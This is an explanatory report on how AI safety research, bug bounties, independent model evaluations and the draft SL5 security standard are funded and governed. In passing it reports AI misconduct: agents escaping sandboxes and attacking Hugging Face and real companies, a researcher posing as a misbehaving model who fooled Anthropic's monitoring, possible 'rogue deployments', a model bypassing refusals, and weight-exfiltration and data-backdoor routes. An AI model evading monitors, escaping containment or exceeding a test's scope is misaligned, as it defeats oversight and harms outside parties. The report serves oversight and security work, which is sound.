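Suppose Anthropic gives a university team $50,000 in credits for Mythos Preview. After the free period, Anthropic set the price at $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At that price, the credits would cover reading a billion tokens of code and writing 200 million tokens of analysis. Suppose also that the chips and electricity for this work cost Anthropic $10,000, which is an invented figure, as are those that follow.

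If the team would never have paid for the model, the gift costs Anthropic $10,000, a fifth of its face value. If the team would otherwise have bought $15,000 worth of use, Anthropic also loses $12,000 in profit on that sale, bringing the cost to $22,000. Frontier developers are often short of computing power. If Anthropic's servers are full and it has to turn away customers who would have paid the normal price, the gift costs the whole $50,000.

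The credits can also be worth less to the team than their face value. If the team could do the same work with an open-weight model for $8,000, it should prefer $9,000 in cash to the credits. The credits are worth much more if no other model can do the work, which was Anthropic's reason for offering Mythos Preview to defenders.

Credits also tie the research to one supplier. Suppose the team spends $20,000 worth of staff time fitting its software to Claude and would have to spend the same again to switch. When the credits run out, a rival model that would save $15,000 over the rest of the project is not worth switching to, so the team stays and starts paying Anthropic. Anthropic may also later change or withdraw the model, so other researchers may be unable to repeat the team's results.

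A funder can avoid much of this by giving cash and letting the researcher choose a model, or by offering credits that work with several suppliers. Such credits are hard for an AI company to offer because it would have to buy access from its competitors. A pooled fund such as the AI Safety Fund could offer them more easily.

### Bug bounties and uninvited testing

A company chooses who receives its grants and credits, but through a bug bounty it can also pay a stranger who finds a serious flaw. In November 2026 OpenAI said it would at least quadruple its payments for critical findings, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, but the announcement did not give exact amounts.

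An increase of this size can change who takes part. With a bounty of $20,000, a skilled researcher who finds a critical flaw every five months on average would earn $4,000 a month, less than most security engineers. A bounty of $80,000 would raise that to $16,000, which might draw some of those engineers away from other work. Higher payments are less likely to persuade people who are willing to sell a flaw to criminals. The crime syndicates RAND described had up to $1 million to spend on one operation, and a flaw that led to a frontier model's weights might be worth a large part of that.

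A bounty's rules normally name the systems that researchers may attack and ban certain methods, commonly flooding a service with traffic, tricking employees and opening other customers' files. These limits protect customers and staff, but they leave important routes of attack untested. RAND estimated that even an amateur would have a 40% to 60% chance of making progress by tricking staff at a poorly protected company. A bounty also does little to test whether an employee would accept a bribe.

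OpenAI has hired an outside security firm, Cathedral, whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI staff to look for weaknesses and test existing protections. Cathedral's chief executive, whose firm has a commercial interest in the arrangement, said OpenAI was "setting an important example".

The rules also protect researchers legally. Laws in the United States and many other countries make it a crime to access a computer without permission, and someone who stays within a bounty's scope has permission. Someone who tests a model uninvited has less protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to use the main anti-hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it is about security flaws, it may not help someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

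Most researchers who test a model's behaviour through an ordinary account are probably more likely to lose the account than to be sued. Their questions look the same as an attacker's. Hugging Face had a similar problem when the guardrails on closed models blocked its work investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. A company could deal with this through a safe harbour, a public promise not to sue or ban people who follow stated rules for testing. To be useful, the promise would have to cover tests for harmful model behaviour as well as software flaws, and let researchers appeal to someone outside the team whose product is at fault.

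Anthropic's three access tiers let approved people use a model with fewer restrictions, for example to look for flaws in a client's network. They don't give anyone permission to attack a network without its owner's consent, and researchers Anthropic turns down have to use the model with its ordinary safeguards.

### Who chooses the questions

Companies tend to fund research that suits their plans. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme aims to spread the use of its models, and Thinking Machines supports research on making open-weight models safer to release. Both may produce useful work. But a researcher who wanted to find out whether OpenAI could protect its model weights from an attack by a foreign intelligence service, and publish the answer, would struggle to fit that project into any of these schemes.

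A funder's choice of theme can matter as much as its choice of projects. Heath reads the word "resilience" as a sign that OpenAI is comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and as something society must withstand. Zaremba told him that there is no way to align fire or electricity, but he also calls alignment critical in his own essay, so the foundation has not given up on making models safer. Still, its $130 billion in OpenAI shares gives it a financial reason to prefer helping hospitals cope with powerful models over asking whether OpenAI should delay them.

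Critics quoted by Boston 25 News say that AI companies give to charity to win goodwill from a worried public. The timing of OpenAI's $1 billion offer lends this some support, because OpenAI made it while under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). A water company that uses the offer to fix its software is safer whatever the motive, but the motive matters more if governments treat the gift as a substitute for rules.

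OpenAI argues that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large-scale computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The company also says that independent research remains essential because outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans.

No foundation can buy a team access to a closed model that its developer refuses to share. But a developer can supply the model and let someone else choose who studies it. OpenAI took a similar approach to funding when it gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project. It says it did not influence the project's existing selection process.

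Even when outsiders select the grant recipients, a company that can close a researcher's account halfway through a project has strong leverage over them, whether or not it uses it. A better agreement would guarantee access until the work is finished, limit the company's review before publication to a few weeks, and let the company delay only details that would help an attacker. The company should pay any cash in advance, so that it cannot withhold part of the grant over an unwelcome result.

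AI companies do not have to act on the research they fund. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, access to its models and technical support for six months from September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that fellows in programmes like this usually have no authority over product releases, and OpenAI did not explain how their findings would affect its decisions. If OpenAI published a response to each finding, readers could at least see which ones it had rejected.

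SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation tested some of these safeguards. The $17.2 million went to the division that looks for outbreaks, while a separate division, with its own leaders and budget, evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's. In April 2026, the second division was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reported that the model sometimes seemed to refuse a dangerous question and then gave the information by answering a closely related one. The division published this finding before the foundation decided to award SecureBio the grant.

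## Who pays for independent model evaluations and inspections

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or inspects its practices. The evaluator needs money and access. The developer can provide both, but it is then paying for a judgement on itself. Donors and governments can pay instead, but the evaluator still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

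### What an evaluation costs

Staff are probably the largest expense. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million and was aiming for $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The target is about $930,000 per person, although the money may have to last more than a year and cover other expenses. Evaluators also compete with AI companies for engineers. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI agents, wrote that the companies' rapidly rising pay made recruitment more dependent on fundraising.

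A thorough assessment takes a lot of staff time. In early 2026 METR studied whether AI agents inside four companies could escape their developers' control. It used six benchmarks (standard sets of tests) and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR thinks the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it could also have read the researcher's notes, the equivalent of a model's written reasoning.

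Many tests also need human participants for comparison. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave a team at the University of Virginia $3.4 million to find out whether a model's scores on biology benchmarks predict what a person can do with its help, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). The team plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields, who will write or correct laboratory instructions using either a frontier model or a web search, assigned at random. The company Signature Science will score the instructions and try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. All the experiments will use standard cell lines and organisms that don't cause disease.

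The grant comes to about $23,000 per student, but it also covers the laboratory work and an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from models without making them less useful. Testing the instructions is better than asking experts to read them, since a convincing protocol can still fail. But the company's staff will do the laboratory work, so the study cannot show whether a novice would have the manual skill to do it.

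The number of students is also a limitation. With 75 in each group and about half succeeding, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 16 percentage points. The study could easily miss a model that raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, unless each student wrote several protocols. The team will also need to compare several models or several kinds of task to find out whether benchmark scores track real ability, because one model provides only one score and one result to compare.

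Computing often costs less than staff. Suppose an evaluator runs a model five times on each of 200 tasks, and the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 in each run. At the price Anthropic set for Claude Mythos Preview, the 1,000 runs would cost $75,000. Tasks that take an agent days would cost far more. Developers often provide this computing free. METR says that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The free tokens it uses for engineering are worth money to METR, though it counts them separately from funding.

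Secure access is the last major cost. In one pilot, outsiders evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using hardware that can prove what software it is running. The security features added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot ran on a single chip, so a larger model could cost more to test this way. Google's own services verified the proof, so outsiders still had to trust Google.

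### Four ways to pay

The source of the money affects who chooses the evaluator, who can stop the work and who decides what the public learns. These are the usual arrangements, though a contract can change any of them:

| Source of money | Who picks the evaluator | Who can end the work | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | The evaluator proposes a project and the developer agrees to it | The developer, by withdrawing access; donors, by not renewing their gifts | The evaluator, except for the developer's confidential information |
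| Fees from the developer | The developer | The developer, within the contract | Whoever the contract names, often with a right of review for the developer |
| A levy or pool | The pool's managers, perhaps by lot | The pool's managers | The pool, under rules it sets in advance |
| Government budget | A public agency | The agency, or the developer if testing is voluntary | The agency, within secrecy laws and its agreement with the developer |

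### Donations

METR relies mainly on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *Why donate?* says that it also cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier policy. Barnes had written that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

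AVERI does take such gifts. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but many employees also own shares that could lose value after a damaging report. METR's rule avoids that conflict, but it also excludes potential donors who are rich and well informed about the subject.

METR now has enough funding to be strict. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Longview's pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

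In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give METR $775,000, plus a matching pledge of $1.43 million. Together, these are about 3% of the $71 million, so METR could lose Tallinn's support without much trouble.

METR refuses companies' money, but critics still question its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, point to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and METR's ban on gifts from employees does not cover investors. His donations make up a small share of METR's income, so direct pressure is unlikely, but METR could answer the criticism better by publishing how much each large donor gives and which AI companies that donor owns shares in.

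FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, has a similar mix of backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its principal supporters in 2025 as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. Some of the money therefore came from AI companies through the AI Safety Fund. The $30 million also has to pay for much more than evaluations, as FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and run more conferences.

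Apollo Research, a company with a public-benefit purpose, tests whether models scheme against their developers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 table lists $315,000 for Apollo, nearly all from Dustin Moskovitz. Apollo also has a grant from the AI Safety Fund and an agreement to work inside OpenAI.

### What donations cannot buy

Developers can limit what an evaluator publishes even when they aren't paying for the evaluation. For METR's 2026 study of AI agents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish.

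Unlike some earlier agreements, this one gave the companies no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) nevertheless describes compromises. Any company could withdraw unannounced before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR rarely contested redactions, and mentioned them only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

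METR says it made these choices because it needs good working relationships. Donations meant the developer could not cut off funding, but it could still refuse the next study. Funding more evaluators would not change this, because they would all have to ask the same few companies for access.

The study still produced a result the companies might have preferred to avoid. METR concluded that their internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that it could not have survived a serious effort to shut it down.

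### Fees from the developer

A developer that pays for an evaluation can get it quickly and choose a firm with the right skills. Developers pay the security-testing firm Irregular for such evaluations. In September 2025, Irregular announced $80 million in funding from investors, who expect it to grow, which it can do only by keeping and adding customers.

Research organisations also take fees from AI companies. Epoch AI lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic as a client for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. This disclosure lets readers take those relationships into account when they read Epoch's results.

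Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points. The report would then cost the evaluator $1 million in expected income from the next year alone, even if nobody at the developer threatened anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the same worry to CNBC, asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

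Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, so being paid by the client doesn't rule out honest work. But accountants follow common standards, and investors or regulators can take action against them if they hide a serious problem. AI evaluation has few such protections. Brundage thinks customers and insurers might provide some by refusing to buy from or insure developers that haven't been audited. The developer would still pay for the audit, but an insurer that expected to cover the losses would want an accurate report.

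### Government budgets

A public agency doesn't need a developer's fees, and it can use secret intelligence about attackers. But when testing is voluntary, it has the same trouble getting access as private evaluators do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (one that worked across many dangerous requests). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI released the model, as it was free to do whether or not the institute had confirmed the fix.

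Public money can also be much larger than most donations. A draft US bill proposed $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The bill would have required developers to hire licensed auditors as well. But a new government can change an agency's budget or priorities, and an agency that wants to promote its country's AI industry may have its own reasons to avoid bad news.

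### A pool, and the evidence from Gujarat

Under a levy or pooled fund, developers pay in but don't choose who evaluates them. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the fund would receive $100 million a year, and none of them could save money by finding a more lenient evaluator. Nobody yet runs such a scheme for frontier AI. The AI Safety Fund pools companies' money, but it awards research grants rather than assigning evaluators to developers.

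The best evidence that this could matter comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, while 233 plants, selected at random, had a new system:

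- the experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent teams repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when about 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were writing down whatever number the customer needed.

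Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator received accurate figures.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pool. A pool without repeat measurements might achieve far less. The AI equivalent of repeat measurements would be to pay a second evaluator to repeat some of the first one's tests without knowing the results. A foundation could fund that now, if developers agreed to give both evaluators access.

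Several differences between factories and AI developers make a similar effect less certain. An inspector can measure smoke again and compare the number with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Gujarat had enough plants and auditors to assign auditors at random, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a team that specialises in biology cannot replace one that studies deception. The Gujarat plants also couldn't refuse an audit, and the regulator could punish them, while evaluators in a voluntary pool would have no such backing.

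AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with. Many work for non-profits and publish for other researchers, who can criticise their methods. They are more likely to ask narrow questions and soften their wording than to invent results. Assigning evaluators at random would reduce these problems, but repeating their measurements might not detect them.

Tech Policy Press cites an older precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now inspects cars and medical devices. Boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections, because an explosion would destroy their own factories and the association would have to pay. AI developers would bear a smaller share of the damage from a stolen or rogue model, so they have less reason to set up a strict inspection body themselves.

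### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. They would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch a model in training, follow decisions and speak to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something similar.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Together they would invest an average of at least $400 million a year, well over five times the commitments METR announced in August. But this is an expectation, and "capacity" could include training Accenture's staff or building tools to sell to other customers.

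Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR and other non-profits are discussing similar pilots that they would pay for themselves. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in more evaluators.

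On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate customers. That earlier partnership seems hard to reconcile with the letter's rule against other significant business.

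Accenture's size offers some protection, because it would survive losing Anthropic's fees, whereas a small evaluator might not survive losing its main customer. But Accenture also has more to gain from a good relationship with Anthropic, because Claude's success helps Accenture sell its services.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI took longer to give details. On 22 September it said that outside groups would assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

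On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
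| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that stay internal |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI supplies computing and tools for at least some of this work. METR's policy rules out payment for its risk assessment. It is less clear who pays the other three, which matters most for Goodfire. Zvi thinks Goodfire's role looks like ordinary contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

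The agreements give assessors much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the dismissals, few employees are likely to volunteer bad news under those terms.

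Apollo negotiated useful rights over publication. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, but it can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers of METR's earlier study had weaker protection, because METR mentioned only the redactions it considered most important.

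OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also has a legitimate security concern, because an outsider with an employee's access is another potential insider threat and Slack messages could reveal algorithmic insights. The company could reduce this risk by letting vetted assessors read messages on company computers in its offices, as its employees do.

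Security explains the choice of subjects less well. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was supposed to be a main purpose of embedding evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as including a company's information security and how it makes safety decisions. By that definition, the four specialised studies OpenAI commissioned don't amount to a full audit.

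### A prize for inspections between rivals

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which builds the software for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, wants AI companies to help inspect each other. In October 2026 it was offering non-government bodies $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections. The inspections would check for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft from a laboratory or a model escaping its test environment.

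*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes three roles in an inspection. An independent supervisor with experience of auditing AI starts and leads the inspection on the public's behalf. A rival laboratory works as the supervisor's contractor, providing specialists, computing and AI tools. The laboratory under inspection agrees to take part to improve its security and earn trust.

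Tallinn has promised at least $5 million. He will add $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million, so the prize reaches $20 million if others contribute $10 million.

The prize is for "initiating" inspections, so a winner would mainly have to persuade two competitors to begin, and would not have to find a serious flaw. This is sensible, because paying for flaws would put a supervisor who inspected a well-run laboratory at a disadvantage. But someone could arrange a token inspection to collect the money, so the judges would need to see that the inspectors had examined important systems and that the supervisor could report the findings.

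Unlike most outside auditors, engineers from a rival company know where a frontier developer is likely to cut corners, but they could also profit most from its secrets. Since they work for the supervisor during the inspection, the supervisor can control what they see and bind them by contract. It could, for example, let them examine a test environment and its network connections but not the training code, and bar them from working on competing models for some months afterwards, though they would still remember any useful ideas they saw.

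Two companies that inspect each other may also go easy on each other, because each knows the other will inspect it too. The supervisor could limit this by writing the report itself and using a different rival for each inspection, though there are few rivals to choose from.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's website was still advertising the prize in mid-November 2026, so probably nobody had claimed it by then. A supervisor has to pay for staff and lawyers before it can win, and may get nothing if one company withdraws. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars to prepare an inspection might attract candidates whom a prize alone would not.

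### When the test itself causes a break-in

Evaluations can create security risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. OpenAI had removed their guardrails and confined them to a sandbox meant to cut them off from the internet. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the agents escaped while looking for existing solutions to the test instead of solving it.

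Anthropic's models also reached real companies' systems during tests. They were told they were in an offline simulation, but a configuration mistake had left a path to the internet open. According to InfoQ (2026), the models treated every machine they could reach as part of the exercise and attacked using fairly basic methods. They had their usual safety training, but not the filters and live monitoring that Anthropic uses for public versions.

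Both developers have far more money and security staff than any independent evaluator. A small non-profit that ran the same kind of test could make the same mistake, and might be unable to pay for the damage. It also has access to unreleased models, so a thief who found the developer's systems too hard to break into might try the evaluator's instead.

METR (2026) describes what it takes to guard against this. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the people working on an evaluation can see a secret model's answers. Everyone else knows the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff log in with hardware-backed keys from approved devices, and automated systems search the logs for signs of intrusion. METR also checks new employees' backgrounds and has outside experts review its defences. It holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor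 found its security controls suitably designed on a particular date but does not show that they worked over the following months.

These measures protect a developer's secrets from leaks. Keeping a hacking model inside its test environment requires other precautions, some of them cheap. One is trying to reach an outside address from within the environment before a test starts, a check that might well have revealed Anthropic's mistake. Continuous monitoring and a person with authority to stop the test cost more, particularly for overnight runs.

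The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* cites researchers who say that the methods for securing tests are largely understood, but that cost and competition discourage developers from using them. Evaluators whose donors pay for published results probably face the same pressures. Suppose a secure test environment costs $100,000 to build and check. That would take a fifth of a $500,000 grant, and an applicant who left it out could promise more research for the same money. A funder can remove this incentive by requiring a security plan and paying for it separately.

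A funder could also pay for one environment that many evaluators share. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. If five organisations shared a $100,000 environment, it would cost $20,000 per organisation. Any flaw in it would affect all five, so the funder should also pay someone to attack it before they rely on it.

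## How privately funded groups write security standards

Inspectors need a list of the protections an AI developer should have. General security standards barely cover model weights or AI chips. Developers and data centre operators therefore either secure their buildings like any other data centre or improvise their own rules, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. The SL5 Task Force has made the most ambitious private attempt to fill the gap, drafting a standard for stopping the most capable states, the attackers at the top of RAND's scale.

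### From grant to draft

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit think tank, started the task force in March 2025 with support from Coefficient Giving. Lisa Thiergart led it with IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner. In May 2025 Thiergart said the group had about 40 people. By the time of IST's *2025 Annual Report*, more than 100 had taken part.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes two tracks of work. The executive track brought together decision-makers from AI companies, chip providers, data centre operators and government to identify what might stop companies from reaching Security Level 5. In the technical track, engineers worked on the standard in groups for machine, network, software, supply-chain and personnel security.

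The task force finished version 0.1 by the end of 2025, according to IST, and published it in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Five of the six authors were on the task force's staff, and the sixth, Reiner, ran IST. The outside specialists advised them and tested the proposals but did not sign the document.

IST's list of supporters for 2025 also includes Amazon's cloud business, Meta, Microsoft and some anonymous donors. The list does not match donors to projects, so it is unclear whether any of that money reached the task force. But companies that might one day have to meet the standard were helping to fund the organisation where the task force wrote it.

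The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, an approach close to Nevo's, but doesn't ask them to work at that level now. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

### Why the draft is an overlay

The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of its controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. An overlay is a document that fills in some of the blanks and adds advice for a particular use, leaving the original text as it is. These four controls show how the SL5 overlay works:

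| NIST control | What NIST leaves open | What the SL5 draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3(8), entry through two interlocking doors | Where to install them | Every entrance and exit of the protected areas |
| SC-29, variety of technology | Which components to vary | Encryption devices on links between sites, from at least two suppliers |
| PS-3, staff screening | How often to repeat it | Every 18 months for ordinary staff, every 13 for the most trusted |
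| SC-7(10), preventing data theft | How often to test for leaks | No figure, so the company decides |

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for choosing this format. Organisations with high security needs already use and trust the catalogue, those that follow it can adopt the new rules more easily, and readers can see exactly what SL5 adds. The format also saves work, since ten of the draft's 43 controls consist mostly of instructions to follow an existing NIST guide on supply chains.

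The 43 controls fall into ten of the catalogue's families. To reach SL5, a company that met all 43 would still have to meet most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's standard for cloud companies that handle secret information. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a free tool for exploring the controls, SL5 will change some of that standard's choices.

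The catalogue has no suitable controls for constructing a building that keeps out spies, so the draft borrows from the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive material.

### Inside the SL5 network

Researchers would work on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It could link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, but every room with access to it would have to meet the same physical security rules. Nobody could use a wireless device in those rooms, and the walls would block radio signals that might reveal what the machines were doing. Machines that process the most sensitive models would also sit in shielded cabinets that cut radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

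The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", smaller and stricter areas within that network. Suppose a researcher wants to study how a model stores knowledge of chemistry, which requires direct access to the weights. She writes her program outside the enclave, because the draft bans interactive coding inside. Once the program passes testing, the company adds a cryptographic signature, which would no longer match if anyone changed the code. The AI chips in the enclave check the signature and do not run unsigned code. Her results leave the enclave through a link with a fixed maximum speed.

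The draft sets looser rules for the rest of the network. AI systems that do research may write far more code than people can review, so the draft lets them run experiments there without full human review, on confined machines with few privileges.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company could earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, so it might lose little money by having no outside connection. But a company that also wanted to sell the model over the internet would have to put a copy of the weights on machines outside the network, and a thief would probably try to steal that copy.

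#### Chips that don't trust their host

An AI chip normally works inside a server whose main processor, the host, sends it data and can often read its memory. An intruder who takes over the host may then be able to read the weights. The draft asks for chips that can shut the host out:

1. Encrypted data arrives at the chip.
2. The chip blocks the host from the part of its memory that will hold the data.
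3. It decrypts the data and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the result.
5. Only then does it let the host use that memory again.

Chips would also encrypt everything they sent one another, and would prove their identity with keys built in at the factory.

No commercial chip does all of this yet, according to the draft. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a sealed area in the host's processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and the protections on commercial chips are not meant to stop physical attacks. A buyer can't add these features later, so AI companies have to ask for them while the chip is being designed.

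Even if a chip runs only signed code, an intruder could send out part of the weights by combining approved operations. For example, they could run an operation that copies a block of memory and then one that sends a block to the host, both of which are harmless in normal use. The chip could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, engineers could combine the operations into larger programs and check that none of these can leak data, alone or together. Nobody yet knows whether either method will work for all the jobs a developer needs to run.

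#### Staff and suppliers

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custody of the weights. Only custodians could enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Everyone would fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and people at the top two levels would also be interviewed, along with their referees.

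The draft's 13-month gap between screenings is more than twice as long as the six months RAND advised in 2024 for people with access at SL3, two levels lower. The comparison is not exact, because the draft also requires continuous monitoring of staff and a new check after a warning sign or a move to a more sensitive job. A company could still reasonably ask why the stricter level needs less frequent screening.

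The draft requires companies to inspect critical hardware parts for tampering, using methods such as X-rays, and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. An attacker could also hide a backdoor in training documents, so companies would hold new data in a separate area until software had screened it, and people would review at least a sample of what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues say that current screening methods are not good enough to catch a sophisticated attacker.

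### How long it would take to copy a model

The limit on data leaving an enclave is there in case everything else fails, and hardware enforces it, as at RAND's SL4. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic already limits outbound data as part of its security measures.

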